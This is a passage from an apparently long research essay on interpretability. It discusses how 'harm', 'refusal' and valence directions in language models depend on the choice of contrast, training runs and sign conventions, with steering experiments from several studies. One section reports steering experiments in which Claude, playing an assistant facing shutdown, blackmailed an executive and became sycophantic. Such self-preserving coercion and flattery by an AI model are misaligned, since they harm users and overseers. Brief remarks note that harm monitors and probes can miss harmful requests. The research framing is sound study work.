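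Neither design is right for every concept, because a non-negative SAE can split one scale into two concepts and a signed SAE can merge two concepts into one scale. Researchers can detect either error by reading the texts at each end and those near zero.

### What "a feature for harm" depends on

When researchers report a feature for harm, they usually mean that the texts with the highest strengths on some entry are harmful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a direction alone doesn't determine which texts those are. With ReLU, an entry is active for every activation on one side of a flat boundary, and the number b sets the boundary's position. The four prompts scored 16 for poisoning a well, 4 for picking a lock, −4 for replacing a lock and −16 for the bread recipe. A boundary at 0 separates harmful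 from harmless. With the same vector, a boundary at 10 picks out only the poisoning, and one at −10 also includes the innocent question about replacing a lock. With TopK, whether an entry is active also depends on how high the other entries score on the same token.

For some arrangements of texts in activation space, no single entry can separate harm from everything else. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU entry can separate a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can put all of its examples on one side and everything else on the other. If bread recipes lay between texts about burglary and texts about poisoning, no single entry could include both crimes and exclude the recipes.

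Dictionary size also matters. Dorrell shows that the best dictionary can't contain both a "dog" entry that is active on every dog and a "labrador" entry that is active only on labradors. It either splits the broad concept into narrower ones or leaves gaps in the broad entry. In one known case of such a gap, an entry for words beginning with S stays inactive on "short", which has its own entry. Similarly, a large dictionary might have entries for poisoning and burglary but none for harm, or a harm entry that is inactive on poisoning. A monitor that relied on that harm entry would miss harmful requests that have their own, more specific entries.

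Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two dictionaries for GPT-2 and found that 657 of the 1,536 entries in the larger one had no close match among the 768 in the smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) varied only the random initialization. For Pythia-160M, the resulting dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger or had more entries active at once, and more after longer training. A harm entry that appears in several runs is therefore better evidence about the model than one that appears in a single run.

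An entry's meaning can change with the texts used to examine it. In an SAE trained on web pages, Dorrell found an entry that responds to islands and beaches on web pages but to nested indentation in code. A harm entry identified from English requests would need the same check on code, other languages and fiction.

Even an entry that passed all these tests would describe only one ray. Researchers sometimes set an entry to a negative strength to suppress its concept. In a non-negative SAE, this pushes activations along −d, which the entry never did during training, so the dictionary provides no information about what lies there. The push might make a model more careful or only make its text worse. To describe the opposite ray as harmlessness, researchers would have to find texts whose activations lie along it and show that those texts share something beyond the absence of harm.

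## Does harmfulness have an opposite?

A bread recipe and a letter comforting a grieving friend are both harmless, but the letter also does some good. To compute a difference in means for harm, researchers have to choose which kind of text to use as the harmless examples, and the resulting vector depends on that choice.

Suppose a model's average activation is (3, 1) on harmful texts, (0, 0) on neutral texts and (−1, 2) on kind texts. Harmful minus neutral is (3, 1), and harmful minus kind is (4, −1). Either vector could be called "the harm direction", but they are about 32° apart, with a cosine of 11/√170, or 0.84.

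The harmless ends differ much more. From neutral texts, the direction straight away from harm is (−3, −1), while the direction toward kind texts is (−1, 2). Their cosine is 1/√50, or about 0.14, so they are nearly at right angles.

| Average activation | Score with harmful minus neutral | Score with harmful minus kind |
|---|---|---|
| harmful, (3, 1) | 10 | 11 |
| neutral, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| kind, (−1, 2) | −1 | −6 |

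The first vector barely distinguishes the letter from the recipe, but the second separates them clearly. Subtracting the first vector from a neutral activation moves it to (−3, −1), where none of the three groups lies, so the subtraction doesn't make the activation kind.

If kindness were the opposite of harm, the average for kind texts would lie on the line through the harmful and neutral averages, on the far side of neutral. If "harmless" meant only the absence of harm, kind and neutral texts would have the same average. In either case, subtracting the neutral average from the harmful one would give the same line as subtracting the kind average. The lines differ here because kind texts differ from neutral ones in a way that has little to do with harm.

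### The case for a canonical harm direction

To say that a model has one canonical harm direction, with a harmful end and a harmless end, is to assume four things:

- **One line:** the model represents harmfulness along a single line.
- **A fixed contrast:** there is one right answer to what harmful texts should be compared with.
- **Stability:** other texts of the same kind give the same vector.
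- **A causal role:** moving activations along the line changes how the model treats harm.

People would still choose the names of the ends, but if all four premises hold, the rest of the description comes from the model.

### One line or several?

Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so a vector built from harmful and harmless requests could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harm from refusal by using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

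Zhao and colleagues examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that chat software adds to the end of a user's message. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by harm, so accepted harmful instructions tended to lie near refused harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by refusal, and accepted harmful instructions lay nearer to accepted harmless ones. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harm vector and the refusal vector was only around 0.1.

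The separation also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers, most strongly in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the same structure appears in five model families.

Harm in a request is also different from harm in an answer. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three copies of a small Qwen model, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir took 50 questions, each with a misaligned answer and an aligned one, and averaged the differences in activation. Because this average describes the answer, a good reply to a harmful request should lie toward the aligned end.

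They warn that this vector may also reflect differences in content or style, and they use it to trace which parts of the model contribute to misalignment rather than to measure misalignment directly. This caution is sensible, particularly because the medical-advice model wrote all the answers.

Even for harm in requests, a single direction may be a good summary without capturing everything. In a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers report that harm directions can vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) probed many narrower concepts within harmfulness and treated them as a subspace with one dominant direction. Steering along that direction nearly eliminated harmful output, with little loss of usefulness.

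Refusal also varies once we look beyond safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, questions with missing information, tasks the model cannot do, and innocent requests that it refused by mistake. For each kind, the researchers took the average activation on requests that the model refused and subtracted the average on benign requests that it answered.

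In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between vectors for different kinds were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Repeated estimates for the same kind had an average cosine above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

Most of these vectors start from the same pool of benign requests, so two of them could have a cosine of 0.5 even if the kinds of refusal had nothing in common except being unlike those requests. If the benign requests and two kinds of refusal were three points at equal distances from one another, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two sides starting at the benign point would have a cosine of exactly 0.5.

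The better evidence for a shared core comes from a sparse autoencoder. Joad and colleagues ranked its features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered benign ones. In a middle layer, 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all eleven kinds of refused request. This may overstate the overlap, because lists that long could include many features that barely distinguish refused requests from benign ones.

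The premise of a single line is therefore too strong. Harm in a request, the decision to refuse and misalignment in an answer need separate vectors, and harm and refusal each have internal structure.

### Harmful as opposed to what?

Joad and colleagues also measured how much the contrast matters. They sorted requests into four groups by whether each was harmful or benign and whether the model refused or answered it. The usual refusal vector comes from subtracting answered benign requests from refused harmful ones, so harm and refusal change together.

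Subtracting answered harmful requests from refused harmful ones gave a vector with a cosine of only 0.47 with the usual vector. The same subtraction with benign requests gave a cosine of about 0.10 with the usual vector. In both cases, the two groups differ only in the model's response, yet the two resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.28 with each other. How the activations represent refusal seems to depend on what the model is refusing.

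The usual vector is the sum of two steps, one from answered benign requests to refused benign ones, and one from those to refused harmful ones. The vector has a cosine of 0.10 with the first step, which changes refusal, so most of it probably comes from the second, which changes harmfulness. Joad and colleagues likewise conclude that the vector reflects the contrast between harmful and benign requests, not refusal in general.

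This is hard to reconcile with the finding that activations group by refusal at the end of the prompt, close to where Joad and colleagues took theirs. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the discrepancy. The benign-refusal vector is also the least certain of the set. Two estimates from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.77, though that is still far above 0.10.

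A related problem is that Bertolazzi and colleagues label prompts as harmful or harmless using the model's own classifications. Their vector therefore separates prompts by how the model classifies them, even when the model is wrong.

One response is to name the opposite. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 1,036 concepts an antagonist, such as deception for honesty. Two language models wrote more than two million stories in pairs that shared a setup and characters, with one story expressing the concept and the other its antagonist. Each concept's vector was the difference in average activation between the two sets of stories.

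Scherbakov and colleagues use calmness to show why the antagonist matters. If we compare calm texts with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, the vector mainly tracks how pleasant the emotion is. Comparing calm texts with anxious ones isolates something more specific. The researchers therefore hold that "the pair, not the concept alone" defines a direction.

One of their pairs is care versus harm. In Qwen3-8B, its vector has a cosine of 0.85 with the vector for warmth versus coldness, whose median cosine with the other concepts is 0.16. The two vectors differ by more than the error in estimating them, so they aren't duplicates. But a harm direction with care as its opposite is largely a coldness direction, and it might rank a charming swindler as less harmful than a brusque surgeon. The collection also pairs physical violence with physical safety, which gives one form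 of harm a different opposite.

Naming an antagonist gives a vector two named ends, but the model may not represent them as opposites. The collection has no neutral stories, so it can't show whether neutral text lies between care and harm.

Researchers could test this by adding to each setup a third story in which nobody helps or hurts anyone. They could then compare the move from neutral to harm with the move from neutral to care. A cosine near −1 between the two moves would mean harm and care are opposites, while a cosine near 0 would mean they are separate. In the example at the start of this section, the cosine is −0.14.

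The fixed-contrast premise fails as stated, because harm can reasonably be compared with care, safety or ordinary text, and these studies give no reason to prefer one. A weaker premise holds: once we have chosen both groups of texts, there is a definite vector between them.

### New texts, same vector?

Harm probes have done worst on stability. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from the everyday instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same sources, but between 0% and 43% accurate on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests.

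The test sets with 0% accuracy contained only harmful requests, so accuracy depended on where the threshold lay. All the harmful requests could fall below the threshold and still score higher than benign ones, so 0% accuracy doesn't mean that the probe pointed backwards.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful content in each request but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as benign. After a language model reworded the same benign content, they classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful requests as well as, or instead of, the harm.

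This is the problem of contrast again. If the harmless examples had included many questions about making bread, phrasing alone would not have separated the two groups, and training would have had to rely on another difference.

In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace found a similar effect near the very start of training. The model had learned almost nothing, yet harm vectors already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. Rewording the test prompts with different vocabulary lowered this to roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so much of the original signal probably came from particular words.

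Matched stories work much better. Scherbakov and colleagues left out the stories from one language, genre or generating model, built vectors from the rest, and compared them with vectors built only from the omitted stories.

| Omitted group | Median cosine, three models | Median AUROC on omitted stories |
|---|---|---|
| one language | 0.95 to 0.96 | at least 0.997 |
| one genre | 0.91 to 0.92 | at least 0.999 |
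| one generating model | 0.87 | at least 0.993 |

These are medians over all the concept pairs, so they don't show how stable the care-versus-harm vector is. The pair for physical violence and safety was among the six most stable when the researchers changed the prompt format.

Language models wrote all the stories, and they may reuse the same vocabulary whenever they depict cruelty or kindness. Scherbakov and colleagues checked ten pairs by replacing the 30 most distinctive words at each end with bland nouns such as "thing" and "place". For nine of the ten, the new vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 with the old one. So the vectors don't depend on a short list of words, although subtler habits of style could still influence them.

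Getting a stable vector also takes more data than getting one that classifies well. With eight stories at each end, vectors separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two such vectors had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories at each end, the median cosine was above 0.99. A harm vector built from a few dozen prompts could therefore classify well and still point in a noticeably different direction from the vector that more data would give.

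### What moving along the line does

In steering tests, adding either the harm vector or the refusal vector made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal alone can't show whether a vector represents harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a question that a model would answer one way if it recognised harm and another way if it was refusing. After an instruction such as making a cake, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

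Without steering, the model answered "No" for the cake. Adding the harm vector changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No". For a harmful instruction, the reversed harm vector changed "Certainly" to "No". These results are good evidence that the harm vector affects the model's judgment of harm with either sign.

A reader of the post objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, because a real refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal vector may work shallowly, by promoting words that express refusal in the context. That weakens the test more as an account of refusal than as evidence about harm, since the harm vector changed the answer in the direction you would expect from its name.

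The question had only two answers, though, and "No" applies to both the recipe and the comforting letter. The test shows that one end of the line makes the model treat an instruction as harmful and the other makes it treat one as not harmful, but it can't show that the second end represents kindness.

A causal role also doesn't identify a unique line. When Joad and colleagues pushed models toward refusal along each of their eleven vectors, the models refused both harmful and benign requests more often. They describe the vectors as acting like a single control knob. At the highest strength, Gemma refused about 90% of requests or more with every vector, but this left little room for differences between vectors. At 30% of that strength, it refused between 38% and 82% of benign requests, depending on the vector.

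The vectors also produced different kinds of refusal. According to a judge model, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations with the vector for tasks it cannot do, and safety or ethics with the general safety vector.

The causal evidence for the misalignment vector is weaker. Adding it raised the number of misaligned answers from 12 to 17 out of 20 in the medical-advice model, from 7 to 10 out of 20 in the finance model and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model. Only the last increase is clearly larger than chance would produce. Haseeb and Tahir report results only for pushing the models toward misalignment, so this test can't show what pushing them toward the aligned end would do.

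Scherbakov and colleagues steered in both directions along nearly all their vectors, using prompts that favoured neither end. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-8B why it was better than similar systems. Steering toward intellectual honesty made it offer to explain its capabilities and limitations, while steering the other way made it call itself "the ultimate genius". A judge model rated replies from 0 to 2, combining how well they expressed the intended concept with their relevance and fluency. At the best settings, the three models averaged between 1.18 and 1.27.

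This is better evidence for real opposites than a probe can give, because reversing a vector often produced the named opposite rather than just less of the concept. But the averages combine results from both directions, so a strong effect in one could hide a weak effect in the other. They also cover more than a thousand concepts, many of which, such as formality and casualness, have more obvious opposites than harm does. For harm, it would be more useful to score each direction separately and let judges answer "kind", "neutral" or "harmful".

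## Reward, valence and the model's own better and worse

A judge who calls a steered reply kind or harmful is applying a human standard. The dog in the hallway showed which end was better for it by walking to the bowl, so no judge was needed. Decision theory specifies exactly how much an agent's choices reveal, including the sign, which is the direction the agent counts as better.

### What choices fix

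A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always picks the option with the highest number or, where chance is involved, the highest average. Suppose an agent prefers cake to bread and bread to nothing, and is indifferent between bread for certain and a gamble that gives cake 25% of the time and nothing otherwise. Utilities of 4 for cake, 1 for bread and 0 for nothing fit these choices, because the gamble averages 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as bread.

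Other numbers fit equally well. Doubling each utility and adding 10 gives 18, 12 and 10, and the gamble still averages the same as bread. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a utility function u fits an agent's choices among gambles, the others that fit are exactly those of the form au + b, where a is positive. With a = −1 and b = 0, the utilities would be −4, −1 and 0. An agent with these utilities would still be indifferent between bread and the gamble, but it would prefer getting nothing to getting cake.

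An analyst could instead record costs, give cake a cost of −4 and say that the agent picks the option with the lowest cost. This changes two signs, as in the tanh unit, and the agent still takes the cake. The agent's choices therefore show which end is better, whatever labels the analyst uses. They don't determine b, so they show that cake is better than bread but not whether bread is good or bad.

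Ren and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models in *AI Wellbeing*. They showed a model pairs of conversations as if it had taken part in them, asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad", and fitted utilities to the answers. They also reported a zero point between good and bad experiences, which requires more evidence than a ranking provides.

But a utility function may only summarise choices. In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) distinguishes numbers that reflect an agent's preferences from an internal quantity that produces those preferences. To find such a quantity in a model, researchers need a line along which shifting the model's activations changes its choices.

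According to Williams, the strongest evidence of this kind comes from Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers. Steering along it could make Gemma-3-27B choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. In that model, then, one end of the direction corresponds to choosing a task and the other to rejecting it, and relabelling the ends would not change this. But removing the direction hardly changed the model's ordinary choices, so it is at most part of what drives them, and the researchers found no steering effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

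Even when one end of a direction is chosen as "better", the direction could represent several things, because "better" can mean going well, pleasant, morally good or, for a statement, true. These can differ within one situation. A burglar who is getting a safe open on a freezing night is making good progress, but the cold is unpleasant, the burglary is wrong, and the tip that the safe holds cash may be false. Experiments on valence, or pleasantness, often involve more than one of these meanings.

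### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary on unemotional text.

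The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 26% of their variance. Joy and contentment lay toward one end, and fear, sadness and anger toward the other. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, position on this component correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so only the size of this correlation is meaningful. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because they would expect a simple embedding model to recover a similar structure from the same stories.

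The result has held up in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis on two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each. The highest correlation with human valence ratings was between 0.72 and 0.83 for every combination of model and stories. The axis depended on the stories, and Gemma's stories gave a cleaner one in both models.

In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only nine emotion categories, including a neutral one. They took the first principal component of the nine average activations as their axis and pointed it toward joy. In Qwen3-4B, this axis separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, although they computed it without using any reviews. Across 14 models, the axes correlated at 0.995 between different sizes of Qwen3 and at 0.585 between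 model families. Pointing every axis toward joy makes positive correlations more likely, so again their size is better evidence than their sign.

In a later paper, *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) objects that building a direction from two labels, positive and negative, "forces a sign". Using nine emotion categories avoids this, but the sign is then undetermined until someone checks where joy falls along the direction.

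That check is not always enough. When Radwan applied the recipe to a network that processes recordings of brain activity, joy and fear fell on the same side of the first component. The component seemed to follow arousal, or intensity, more than pleasantness. Pointing it toward joy would have made fear positive too, so Radwan used labels to build the axis for that network.

### A reversal that comes from the sign rule

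Xing, Liu and colleagues (*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, 2026) show how a sign rule can make two models appear to disagree. They studied three models that accept both images and text, using six emotions and seven collections of stories or pictures. For each model and collection, they computed the first two principal components of the six emotion vectors. They chose the signs so that the first component correlated positively with human ratings of pleasantness and the second with ratings of arousal.

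The rule worked well for the first component, which had a median correlation of 0.90 with pleasantness, but it was less reliable for the second. On one set of face photographs, the second components of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 had a correlation of −0.92 with each other. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the two models rank emotions by intensity in opposite orders.

But the two components' correlations with human arousal ratings were only 0.23 and 0.03. Two unrelated sets of six normally distributed scores would have an average correlation of 0.375, ignoring sign, so these correlations gave almost no basis for choosing a direction. Reversing InternVL3.5's component would change its correlation with the human ratings from 0.03 to −0.03, and its correlation with Qwen3-VL's component from −0.92 to 0.92. The models had nearly the same component, and a trivial difference in the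 ratings determined which way each one pointed. Xing and colleagues also warn against interpreting the negative correlation as evidence of opposite orderings.

### What Claude chooses, and when it blackmails

Agreement with human ratings shows that a model represents which emotions people find pleasant. To connect the vectors with the model's own choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time. They summarised the choices with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players based on who beats whom. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

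Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity's description raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more strongly a vector's activation had already correlated with high scores, the more adding that vector tended to raise scores (r = 0.85).

This comes closer to the dog and the bowl than the earlier experiments did. If psychologists had always scored misery as positive, the correlation with human ratings would change sign, but adding "blissful" would still make Claude choose an activity more often. But the push acted on the description of the activity, so it may have changed what the activity seemed to be. Claude might then have picked the more pleasant-sounding option because an agreeable assistant would say that.

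Valence predicts Claude's conduct less neatly. In one test, Claude played an assistant that was about to be permanently shut down and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector led to blackmail in 72% of trials, and subtracting the same amount led to none, so the sign of that vector matters. But adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector lowered the rate of blackmail.

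If blackmail depended on valence alone, steering with "happy" and steering with "sad" should have had opposite effects. They did not, and Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence by itself is not enough to drive the behaviour. But as Williams points out, they steered with individual emotions and not with the first principal component, which corresponds to valence. "Happy" and "sad" also differ in ways other than pleasantness, so the result doesn't show what steering along that component alone would do.

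The pleasant end is not the morally good end either. Subtracting nervousness, an unpleasant emotion, made Claude blackmail more often while expressing few moral reservations. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic. For example, one user was afraid of painting disasters because their paintings seemed to come true. Without steering, Claude suggested coincidence and selective memory, but with "loving" added, it told the user they might have "extraordinary intuition".

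### Rewarding a ruler and punishing a rolodex

Emotion vectors come from stories about feelings, so their ends unsurprisingly correspond to feelings. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to start from reward alone. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train language models to walk through a maze. At each step, the model read what lay to the north, east, south and west and answered with a single letter.

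The maze contained three emojis (a rolodex, a ruler and a receipt), which the researchers chose because they lack good or bad associations. Stepping on one brought a reward, stepping on another brought a penalty, and stepping on the third brought a very small penalty. The researchers call these tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but the models never saw those names.

They computed a reward vector by taking the average activation on routes that ended on Gold and subtracting the average on all other routes. They computed a punishment vector the same way for Mold, and the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. With only two kinds of route, the vectors would be exactly opposite by definition, since each subtraction would be the other reversed. With three equally common kinds whose averages were equally far apart, the cosine between the vectors would be −0.5.

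The vectors also stayed nearly opposite when the researchers subtracted only the Path average from each, so Path must lie roughly between the other two averages. If the three averages were equally spaced, the cosine would be +0.5. The same kind of comparison, with a neutral midpoint, would show whether harm and care are opposites.

Steering with the Gold vector made models' answers more positive in tone, raised their stated confidence and made models comply more readily with requests. Steering with the Mold vector had the reverse effects and also caused loops of self-doubt, in which models kept interrupting sound reasoning to start again. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, activations also lay further toward the Gold end when the model's answer was correct.

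The emojis might still have carried some association, and a later post, *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, calls the maze only "(mostly)" neutral. Han and colleagues tested for such associations by swapping the rewarded and punished emojis, and found that the effects followed the reward rather than the emoji.

When Han and colleagues swapped the rewards, training produced a different model, which headed for the other emoji. In both models, the vector for the rewarded emoji made answers more positive. Swapping the labels would only have reversed the vector, leaving the model unchanged.

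This line existed before the reward training, since the same vectors had similar effects on models that had never been in the maze, including models with no chat training. But vectors built from the maze routes of untrained models did not line up with pleasant and unpleasant emotions in the same way. Training seems to have attached the rewarded routes to one end of the line and the punished routes to the other. Han and colleagues call the line a functional welfare axis because it appears to track the model's success or failure in reaching its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

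Most of the effects persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The axis may therefore mark what the model has been trained to do, whether or not the training used rewards.

The link with pleasantness is also weak. Williams reports that Gold fell on the pleasant side of the emotion vectors' first component and Mold on the unpleasant side, but that the cosine between the two axes was only 0.12 (about 83°). That is larger than random vectors would usually give in a model with thousands of dimensions, but small enough that things could often go well without being pleasant.

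### Being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B without training the model. They started from 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives only "+1" or "−1" as feedback. In their example, the rule is to include a dash, and once the assistant has worked this out, it writes, "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it."

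The assistant satisfies the rule at the dash. For each conversation, the researchers therefore subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it. The resulting value axis is meant to run from "this isn't working" to "this is working". The vector could partly reflect position in the paragraph, so its effects on other tasks are more informative than its accuracy on this one.

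On competition mathematics problems, Qwen's activations dropped toward the low end just before it changed course with a word such as "Wait" or "Actually". It backtracked less often when steered toward the high end and more often when steered toward the low end. In programming tasks, steering toward the high end gave shorter solutions with fewer comments, while steering toward the low end gave long solutions full of rambling explanation.

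Jiang and colleagues also showed Qwen its unfinished solutions and asked whether they would turn out to be correct. A push toward the high end of the vector made Qwen answer "yes" more often. When they asked instead whether the solutions would be incorrect, the same push made it answer "yes" less often. A vector that only promoted agreement or the word "yes" would have increased "yes" answers to both questions, so the high end appears to represent expected success.

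They then changed the model's preferences with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They trained 50 copies of the model to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The preferred word had the highest score on the value axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. For ten more copies, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers so that the models learned to avoid the word. The avoided word then had the lowest score in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

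The change carried over to unrelated work. When the instructions for a programming task asked a model to use its preferred word in function and variable names, the model wrote fewer comments, as it did when steered toward the high end. Models trained to avoid the word wrote more comments. Reversing the preference training therefore moved the word in the opposite direction along a line the researchers had already fixed. However, the shift for avoided words was only about a third as large, and both shifts were modest.

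A high score on this axis does not indicate a preference. Raising the value at an option's place in the user's list did not make Qwen pick that option more often, and Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as reflecting the model's confidence in what it is doing. In Claude, adding "blissful" to an activity's description did make the model choose it. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is a reason not to treat "going well" and "pleasant" as one direction.

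### The good, the true and the agreed

Being confident that an answer is right is close to believing it is true. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) go further and argue that models judge what is good and what is true along a single axis, which they call the valence-assent axis.

Researchers asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the first principal component of its activations. They chose the sign that made "support" positive. Steering toward support made the model rate news headlines as more positive and favour the positive word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect". It had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". Steering shifted value and sentiment judgments in the same way in all eight models they tested.

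The choice of which end of this axis to call positive is a convention, but under either choice, supporting a statement and treating a headline as positive lie at the same end in these models. If Lu and colleagues had made "oppose" the positive end, steering in the positive direction would have made the models treat the headlines as negative.

The evidence that truth lies on the same line is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues asked the model about simple facts of alphabetical order and took the first component of the resulting activations as a truth axis. Scores on this axis and the judgment axis had a correlation of 0.995, but scores can be highly correlated even when the axes point in very different directions. If all true statements lay at (1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1), scores along the two coordinates would have a correlation of 1, although the coordinate axes are perpendicular.

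Steering gives better evidence that the axis affects factual answers, and it also shows that the positive end does not represent truth. When the researchers steered the model toward agreeing with a false claim about which of two words comes first in the dictionary, it often invented a reason. For example, it justified putting "ice" before "house" by stating that "i" comes before "h". In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones. The positive end therefore seems to represent what the model is inclined to endorse, much as many correctness probes point toward probable answers.

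In all of these tasks, the model also has to give a verdict, such as "support" or "right". A general tendency to approve could explain much of the overlap between them. Reversed questions like those Jiang and colleagues used would help separate approval from truth, because the correct answer to "Is this statement false?" is yes exactly when the statement is not true.

There are different kinds of goodness, such as moral and grammatical. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an action was unrelated to the grammar. The correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77, and the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water in villages 9.29.

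Morality also influenced price ratings. When asked for the economic value of objects mentioned alongside good and bad deeds, Qwen2.5 7B gave ratings that correlated much more strongly with the morality of the deed (r = 0.73) than with the retail price (r = 0.24). When Cho and colleagues reversed each activation's component along a moral vector, the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. The models' moral ratings, however, hardly depended on grammar or price. A researcher who uses moral examples to identify a direction's "good" end may therefore see it respond to grammar and price too, without having found a general direction for goodness.

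### Preference, judgement or role-play

Williams examines whether any of these directions count as valence, even in a functional sense that sets consciousness aside. Valence requires an internal state that has a sign, comes in degrees and changes with the situation. The emotion vectors and the welfare axis meet these conditions, but so would several other kinds of state.

A value-related direction could represent a preference, which steers a system toward a goal without being pleasant or unpleasant to have. It could also represent a judgement, like that of a chess player who follows the state of a game closely while feeling little about it. The welfare and value axes look much like that kind of judgement. Williams adds that people often become more anxious as they get closer to a goal, so a situation can become less pleasant even as it improves.

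The third possibility is role-play, in which the model keeps track of a character's pain without being in pain, as an actor does. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion vectors for itself, for the user and for characters in stories. The vectors distinguish the person speaking from the other person in the conversation, but no set of them is specific to Claude. The pleasant end of the component could therefore describe whichever character the text is about. This doesn't rule out valence, since people may also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's.

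Valence would differ from these alternatives in its effect on action. Pleasure typically motivates "more of this" and displeasure "less of this", and Williams argues that experiments have barely tested for this effect in language models. A change of tone, more refusals or a drop in confidence doesn't show that a model is trying to prolong one state or escape another.

In the closest attempt, Ren and colleagues let models end conversations. Models tended to end those with low fitted utilities, although the relationship was much weaker in some models than in others. Williams suggests another explanation, that models learn which topics are inappropriate and therefore both leave such conversations and describe them as unhappy. The researchers didn't steer the models' activations, and they gave the models no equivalent way to ask for more of a conversation.

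Animal research offers a test that depends less on emotional language. Researchers teach an animal that one signal means food and another means something unpleasant, then present a signal halfway between them. Animals in a bad state more often treat it as the unpleasant one. None of the three main studies that Williams reviews tested language models for a bias like this.

Ren and colleagues' experiment could also give models two commands, one to end a conversation and one to extend it. Researchers would hold the conversation fixed, push the model's activations each way along a candidate axis, and record which command it used. The commands would need neutral names, swapped between trials, so that a vector could not pass the test merely by promoting a cheerful word. If one push reliably led the model to extend conversations and the other to end them, the axis would have an end that the model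 seeks and an end that it avoids. Role-play could still explain the result, because a model playing a character in pain might also end the conversation.
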